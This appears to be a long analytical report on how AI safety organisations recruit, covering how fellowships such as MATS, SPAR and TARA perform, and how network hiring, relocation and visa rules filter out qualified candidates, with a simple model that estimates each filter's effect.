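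Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its permanent staff but not for fellows. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, so the fellowship is one of the best routes into the company. A Kenyan engineer could get a visa if Anthropic hired her directly, but she could not do the four-month fellowship that might lead to that job.

In-person programmes can help potential co-founders build trust, which is hard to do online. On MATS's recruitment page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the company almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because the founders needed to know and trust each other first. The page also features Naci Cankaya, who studied physics in Aachen, did research with mentors at both SPAR and MATS, and now works at MIRI. His career suggests that a remote programme like SPAR can lead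 to an in-person one like MATS, although MATS naturally chose success stories for the page.

### How remote fellows fared

MATS's 2024 extension could have been a useful comparison. After the main programme, 36 fellows continued their research for four months, 45% of them in London, 11% in Berkeley and 45% remotely (rounded). Remote fellows mainly cited visas and personal reasons. MATS noted that foreigners could do independent research in Britain for up to six months, while American rules typically limited visits to three. Some fellows living elsewhere in the United States also preferred to stay where they were.

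About five months after the extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job. MATS did not report these results by location. A lower success rate among remote fellows would be hard to interpret anyway, because a visa problem that kept someone in India might later force them to turn down a job in Berkeley, however good the remote training was.

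Some fellows had anticipated this problem. A survey at the end of the extension covered 16 people, most of them from the London office. Between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location, including the shortage of jobs outside the Bay Area and the lack of research communities in places such as India. MATS's list of improvements included more ways for remote fellows to meet other people.

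SPAR, run by the nonprofit Kairos, reaches many more countries, with 309 participants in 55 countries in its autumn 2025 round. Kairos (2026) reports that the most recent round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 applicants, or about one in 12, a much higher rate than at the most selective fellowships.

Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in any of its programmes, which include workshops and support for university groups as well as SPAR. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and then checked each case by hand. Eighty is small compared with the number of participants in a single SPAR round, but Kairos counted only jobs at organisations that met a fairly high bar, and many participants were probably still students. Kairos did not say how many of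 the 80 lived outside the hubs or had to move for the job.

AI Safety Camp has the most detailed evidence on an online programme. Its organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin to trace 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one published research on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. After excluding those who already had research experience in related fields, Holton and Yagudin judged that eight had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Their middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000, within a range of $6,000 to $60,000.

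One of the eight went on to Redwood Research, so starting online does not rule out a job at an office-based employer. But the estimate depends on Holton and Yagudin's reading of people's careers, and the directors of Arb Research had attended the camp themselves. The camp also recruits people who are already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have entered the field without it.

### Would they have got there anyway?

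That doubt applies to every programme here. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, examined 17 of the field's training and career programmes, including all six in the table. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

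MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This would be weak evidence that MATS widened the pool if most of them were already about to get such jobs. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of MATS alumni in one survey would have taken part without a stipend, and argued that people this motivated were likely to enter the field anyway. The same survey result suggests that the stipend matters to many of the others. Paying fellows could therefore widen the pool, since someone with rent to pay may be unable to take three months off work without a stipend.

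Programmes could better measure whether they help by comparing applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Selectors accept applicants who score above a certain level. People just above and just below that level are probably very similar, so a large difference in their later careers would be good evidence that the programme helped. Researchers could find many of the careers on LinkedIn without a survey, although programmes would need a lawful basis for using the scores. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

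Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field quickly, not to train only those who would otherwise have stayed out. A commenter suggested going further by allocating some places at random among the best applicants. MATS's defenders objected that this would mean accepting slightly weaker fellows when AI may match human abilities within a few years. Comparing people whom MATS has already rejected would not require accepting weaker fellows.

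Even a good comparison would not show whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If a fellow from Nairobi gets a job that an equally good fellow from London would otherwise have taken, the programme has made recruitment fairer but has not added anyone to the field. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found that came close to measuring this was 80,000 Hours, which also recommends candidates to employers. It identified 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

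The largest collection of alumni records is also inconclusive. Chris Clay gathered more than 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80% of the people worked in AI safety. But Clay estimated in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. People who stayed in the field have more reason to list a safety fellowship on their profile, so the share among all alumni is probably lower.

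### Training close to home

Local programmes can help people who cannot leave a job or a family for three months. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers, AI Safety South Africa runs courses from Cape Town, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub offers desks and events. Groups in India and Latin America also run courses and fellowships. There are few published figures on how many of their members find safety jobs.

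The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) has given a fuller account of its first course, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks and worked in pairs, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They used material from ARENA, a course in the technical skills that safety research requires. ARENA takes five weeks full-time, so TARA left some of it out.

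TARA chose 21 people from 46 applicants, and 19 finished. The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*. The whole course cost less than MATS pays one fellow in stipends. The comparison favors TARA, because volunteers ran the course in free rooms and participants supported themselves, but it shows that people can learn the basics near home for little money. On average, participants estimated that they had a 42% chance of finishing the ARENA material alone.

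By the time of the report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time safety work. TARA attributes the three jobs directly to projects from the course. Four of 19 participants is a promising start for people who kept working or studying during the course, but TARA had no comparison group, and some of them might have found the work without it.

TARA's organisers thought they had done too little to connect people with employers and fellowships after the programme. This is a serious gap in a remedy for network hiring, because a Melbourne engineer with new skills may still know nobody in London. TARA has since expanded to Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Kyriacos reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* that it had accepted about 75 people for its first round of 2026 and had room for nine more. Someone in Manila could attend without a visa,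 while many people in the region would need one for Berkeley or London.

Wanjiru already has the technical skills that TARA teaches, so a group in Nairobi would help her mainly through its contacts. A researcher there could supervise her on a project and give her a reference, but the reference would help her with employers in Berkeley only if they knew the researcher. A local group may therefore need a few well-known mentors, perhaps working remotely, before its recommendations help its members.

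### Work tests before references

Employers can also mark an anonymous work test before they see an applicant's references, so that a famous referee cannot influence the score. The research team that paid 50 applicants about $200 each for a four-hour test spent roughly $10,000. Paying SPAR's 6,000 applicants the same amount would cost $1.2 million, excluding the cost of marking. Large programmes therefore need a shorter test or a first round based on written applications.

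FAR.AI limits its programming assessment to 72 minutes, followed by two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. It may find another way to assess people who are not available for the trial, which could help a candidate who cannot get a visa or leave a sick parent.

Take-home tests have become harder to trust now that AI models can complete many of them. MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless a test explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule. Asking candidates to explain their answers on a video call would make cheating harder but take more staff time. If employers instead rely more on references, candidates without contacts in the field will be at a greater disadvantage.

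The fellowships differ in how early they check references. Anthropic checks them with the initial application, before any technical assessment. Astra checks them alongside a coding test, before its longer work tests. MATS decides whether to contact referees after seeing how an applicant does in the first two stages, and it sends them a form instead of asking for a letter. Wanjiru would have the best chance at MATS of showing her ability before her references are considered.

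Astra requires at least two references and encourages applicants to include someone from Constellation's network. One of the easiest ways to meet such a person is to work at Constellation. Its *Visiting Fellowship* pays for travel and housing, but it is for people who already work full-time on AI safety, and they must generally spend at least three days a week in the Berkeley office. Newcomers who get into Astra leave with excellent contacts, and over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Outsiders no longer need to know an employer, but it helps to know someone at an earlier stage, when they apply to Astra.

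### Sharing applicants

A rejected applicant may be nearly as good as an accepted one. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers for promise and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual scores often moved by a point or more out of ten. The researcher had originally rated one of the two strongest performers below average. Selectors this uncertain will reject some people whom another organisation would be glad to hire.

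*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes several ways to keep such people in the field. Programmes could tell applicants when they had met the standard and were rejected only for lack of space. They could also list similar programmes in rejection emails, or invite applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected straight to interview. The first two would take almost no time or money and could stop good candidates from concluding that they were not wanted.

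Kairos is building a shared database called Talent Commons, which several organisations in the United States are already testing. With their consent, it will hold information about people who have applied for jobs or taken part in programmes. They will be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it or leave the database. According to its advert for a *Head of Talent Operations*, Kairos wants to connect programmes including MATS, GovAI and Horizon, which places fellows in American government. The advert says that good matches currently depend on "whether someone thinks to ask Neav", a member of Kairos's staff. GovAI planned to expand its own referral pipeline when it advertised for a *Talent Program Manager*.

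Including rejected applicants could make a real difference to Wanjiru, because other employers could find her once she had applied to a participating organisation, even if she was rejected and knew no one. But Kairos hopes the database will become the usual place to look for candidates. If it does, people who have never applied to a participating organisation could become even harder to notice, especially if employers advertise fewer jobs.

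When employers share assessments, they also share mistakes. Suppose Wanjiru has a 20% chance of impressing any one selector. If three selectors judge her independently, the chance that at least one is impressed is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If the second and third accept the first one's opinion, the chance is only 20%. A database would avoid this by passing on her work test without the score, so that each employer marks it independently.

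MATS already uses a common application within its own programme. Applicants fill in one initial application and can then apply to as many research groups as they like within the tracks that accept them. Each group ranks its applicants, applicants rank the groups, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. The mentors come from many of the field's main employers, so one application can reach several employers who don't know the applicant. Kairos hopes to build a common application system for research programmes, but employers would have to agree on a timetable and a first test before they could fill permanent jobs this way.

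## How many qualified people are lost, and which filter matters most?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the qualified people whom AI safety employers lose because of network hiring, location or immigration rules. Employers can count the applicants they reject, but not the people who never apply because, for example, the job is in Berkeley. Zurek warned in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that fellowships may be losing many promising people, some for quite random reasons, but did not estimate how many. Any estimate has to combine patchy evidence about applicants, data on where AI researchers live, and a lot of guesswork.

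### How many applicants are good enough?

Employers give conflicting accounts of how many applicants are qualified. Zurek heard that a typical generalist post draws hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. But in the 2026 interviews about career changes, a hiring manager reported routinely finding at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance.

Both accounts can be true. One organisation received 670 applications for a post. If 20 of those applicants were good, they would be only 3% of the total, so a reviewer would find almost nobody suitable, yet the employer would still turn away 19 good people. The two accounts may also describe different stages of hiring, since some candidates who look qualified on paper do badly in a work trial.

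The number of qualified applicants also depends on the type of job. The organisers of a new training programme for generalists wrote in 2026 that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. They were recruiting for their programme, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also counted knowledge of AI safety as a core requirement, which rules out a capable operations manager who is new to the subject. Some people in the field think such a manager could learn enough in a few weeks, while others doubt it, at least without a lot of individual mentoring. If a few weeks is enough, many of the applicants whom employers call unqualified could be useful after a short course.

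MATS has published the number of applicants who reached each stage of its summer 2026 fellowship. The table uses figures from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a minimum screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to individual research groups | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one group | 519 | 23.6% |
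| Appeared on at least one group's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Between 6% and 90% of these applicants were "qualified", depending on the standard. The 63 people whom a group ranked but who received no initial offer are perhaps the most informative. Mentors thought them good enough to list, and they made up a third of everyone ranked. But they went onto a waiting list, and some may have found a place later or joined another programme. Rejected applicants can also reapply, and MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mainly because more of them got through the early stages.

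In summer 2026, a recruiter tried to match experienced operations staff with AI safety employers. Employers had filled only seven of 27 senior operations posts in six months, although many searches drew hundreds of applicants. The recruiter first assumed suitable people were rare, but changed their mind after meeting many who had both the experience and a serious interest in AI risk. Some had never got past the first stage of a hiring round, while others had reached the last stage but were rejected because the employer decided they did not fit its culture.

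One critic replied that if employers reject someone both at first glance and after long consideration, they may have noticed a real problem with the candidate. The recruiter's referrals could help settle this. If employers hire the people referred and they do well, the earlier rejections will look like mistakes. When the account was written, the recruiter had made about 60 referrals, too recently for many to have led to offers.

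### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

Applicant figures leave out people who never apply. For technical researchers, data on who publishes at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, give some idea of where non-applicants might be. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 47% of the NeurIPS researchers it sampled in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Over the same period, the share working outside their home country fell from 55% to 42%.

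MacroPolo closed in 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued its work in September 2026 with a sample of more than 10,000 authors. Its figures for 2022 differ slightly from MacroPolo's.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |

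About two-thirds of the 2025 authors would therefore have to move to the United States to work in a Berkeley office. Visas also affect many who already live there. Only 13% of all authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of those still work there, so they make up about a third of US-based authors. The other two-thirds took their first degree elsewhere. Some will have since become citizens or permanent residents, but others would need a new employer to sponsor them before they could change jobs.

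Researchers who reach the United States tend to stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-educated researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese ones. More people seem to be lost because they never arrive. Fortune (2026) reported a Stanford study which found that the flow of AI researchers into the country had fallen by 89% since 2017, though more were still arriving than leaving.

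The share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes this to both tighter American visa rules and better jobs in China, but its data cannot separate the two effects. Any count of people that Berkeley nonprofits lose to visa rules should exclude researchers who prefer to work in China.

Even so, the number of AI researchers outside the United States is large compared with the AI safety field. NeurIPS accepted papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and roughly 17,000 of them worked abroad if the sample is representative. If 1% of those 17,000 were able and willing to do safety research, that would be 170 people, more than a quarter of the 600 technical staff whom McAleese counted that year. The 1% is a guess, and some of the 170 would already work for a safety team in London. Data on conference authors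 also doesn't indicate where to find good policy analysts or operations managers.

### What happens to a thousand qualified people

The effect of each filter depends on how many people pass the others. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for safety jobs in a hub. Employers would notice 40% of them, 50% could move to the hub, and 60% could get permission to work there (these rates are invented). If passing one filter doesn't change a person's chance of passing another, 120 people remain (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). If everyone could get a work permit, 200 would remain.

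The filters are probably not independent. Someone who studied at Stanford or did a fellowship in Berkeley is more likely both to know people in the field and to have the right to work in the United States. If 80% of the noticed people could move and 80% of those could get a permit, 256 would remain, compared with 320 if permits were no obstacle.

Removing the network filter instead would raise the total from 256 to 340, if the overall rates stay at 50% for moving and 60% for permits. Of the 600 people whom employers do not notice, 180 could move and 280 could get a permit. About 84 could do both, assuming that the two are independent within this group.

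| Change | People remaining if the filters are independent | People remaining if the noticed pass more easily |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 256 |
| Everyone can get a permit | 200 | 320 |
| Everyone can move | 240 | 320 |
| Employers notice everyone | 300 | 340 |
| Remote jobs that need neither a move nor a permit | 400 | 400 |

The network filter matters most here because it has the lowest assumed pass rate. If employers noticed 60% of qualified people and only 40% could get permits, permits would matter most in the independent version. In both versions shown, most of the excluded people fail at least two filters, so removing only one would not help them. Wanjiru, the invented engineer in Nairobi, would gain little from an easier visa if no employer had read her application. A remote job helps more people than removing any single filter because it removes two, provided the employer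 can legally hire in their countries and the hours are bearable.

Employers may underestimate the permit filter if they judge it by their own candidates, because people who lack access to a permit rarely become known to the field. In the second version, such people make up 20% of those employers notice but 40% of all qualified people. A hiring manager could therefore honestly report that visas rarely cause trouble.

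There is little evidence for the real rates. The operations recruiter knew of about 200 open roles, but only about 110 were fully public, so someone who relied on adverts would have missed about 45% of them. About half of the successful senior operations searches were also closed rounds. These figures come from one person with unusually good contacts, but they suggest that a pass rate of 40% for outsiders is plausible.

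My best guess would differ by employer.

The network filter affects every kind of job, including remote ones, so it probably excludes the most people across the field. Work permit rules keep few well-paid engineers out of London jobs, but they may be the greatest obstacle for a Berkeley campaign group that has to enter the H-1B lottery.

### What a larger pool buys

An employer that reaches more qualified people can choose a better one, but the gain from each further increase shrinks as the pool grows. On the bell curve used earlier to compare office and remote hiring, the best of 10 people is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Expanding the pool from 10 to 100 therefore adds a full standard deviation, while expanding it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7.

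Imperfect selection shrinks the gain further. If assessments correlate 0.5 with performance (1 is perfect and 0 is useless), the top scorer's expected performance is only half as far above the mean as their score. The expected gain from choosing among 1,000 people instead of 100 therefore falls from 0.7 to a little under 0.4 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is worth 40% of an average researcher's output, as in that comparison, the person chosen from the larger pool would produce about 10% more than the person chosen from the smaller one.

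A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for a good selection process. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* implies correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 between applications and mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. The samples had only 55 to 67 fellows, and fitting several measures to so few people tends to exaggerate their accuracy. But the analysis covered only people MATS had admitted, which tends to make selection look less accurate than it is.

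Some tests are much worse. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that admitted applicants tended to have higher scores on a standard coding test than rejected ones. Among those admitted, however, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings, and the correlation was slightly negative in two of the three cohorts. An employer that chose people by such a test could gain very little from advertising worldwide.

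MATS's growth offers a rough check on the theory. Completed applications rose from 878 in its seventh cohort to 1,454 in its eighth, then fell to 1,296 in its ninth. The larger pool produced no visible improvement in average ratings, which stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*.

In theory, if MATS had filled 80 places from each pool, the rise from 878 to 1,454 applicants would have improved the average fellow by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, again assuming a correlation of 0.5. Around 100 ratings per cohort are too few to reliably detect a difference that small. Mentors may also have judged fellows against others in the same cohort, which would hide any improvement. And the extra applicants may have been weaker than the earlier ones, in which case the number of qualified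 applicants grew less than the total.

### If nobody is free to supervise them

A wider search may change who gets hired without changing how many people work in AI safety. If a research group's senior staff can supervise only one more junior researcher, the group will hire one person whether 50 or 500 apply, though the person hired from the larger pool might be a slightly better researcher.

This objection is largely right for junior researchers at organisations short of supervisors, as many told MATS they were, but it is less convincing for fellowships. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to accept 80. MATS's own capacity limited the programme more than a shortage of volunteers did. But some of those volunteers may not have been good mentors, and supervising a fellow for a few months is a smaller commitment than managing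 an employee.

Better applicants can also lead a programme to expand. ERA, the fellowship provider, once accepted 31 of 631 applicants for a summer programme, more than it had expected, because the applications were so good. Zurek found that many research fellowships and at least a few policy fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. When programmes have unfilled places because too few applicants meet the standard, reaching more qualified people increases the number who enter the field.

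The case for a wider search is much stronger for senior staff. A senior researcher who can work alone doesn't need supervision, and one who supervises three juniors makes room for four people. An immigration rule or office requirement that keeps out such a researcher can therefore also prevent the hiring of juniors who pass every filter themselves, such as locals who don't need a visa.

Not every senior recruit would have this effect, since some dislike managing people and those from other fields may need help themselves at first. But Zurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so some of the missing supervisors could be experienced managers from other technical fields. Employers also don't always require long experience. In the *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, only 11 of 69 openings stated a minimum number of years, and the median was four.

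For the most specialised senior posts, the filters can decide whether the employer hires anyone. Suppose only five people in the world could do a job and would accept it. With the independent rates used above, each has a 12% chance of passing all three filters, so there is a 47% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.88⁵). That chance rises to 67% if permits are no obstacle, 83% if the employer notices all five, and 92% if the job is remote and needs neither a move nor a permit.

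Real senior candidates would pass these filters at different rates. They are more likely than juniors to have publications that make them known and help them qualify for an O-1 visa, but they often find it harder to move because of their families. Location may therefore be the filter that excludes most potential supervisors. Remote work would bring some of them in but separate them from juniors in Berkeley, so an employer with enough money could hire a few juniors near the supervisor to share an office with them.
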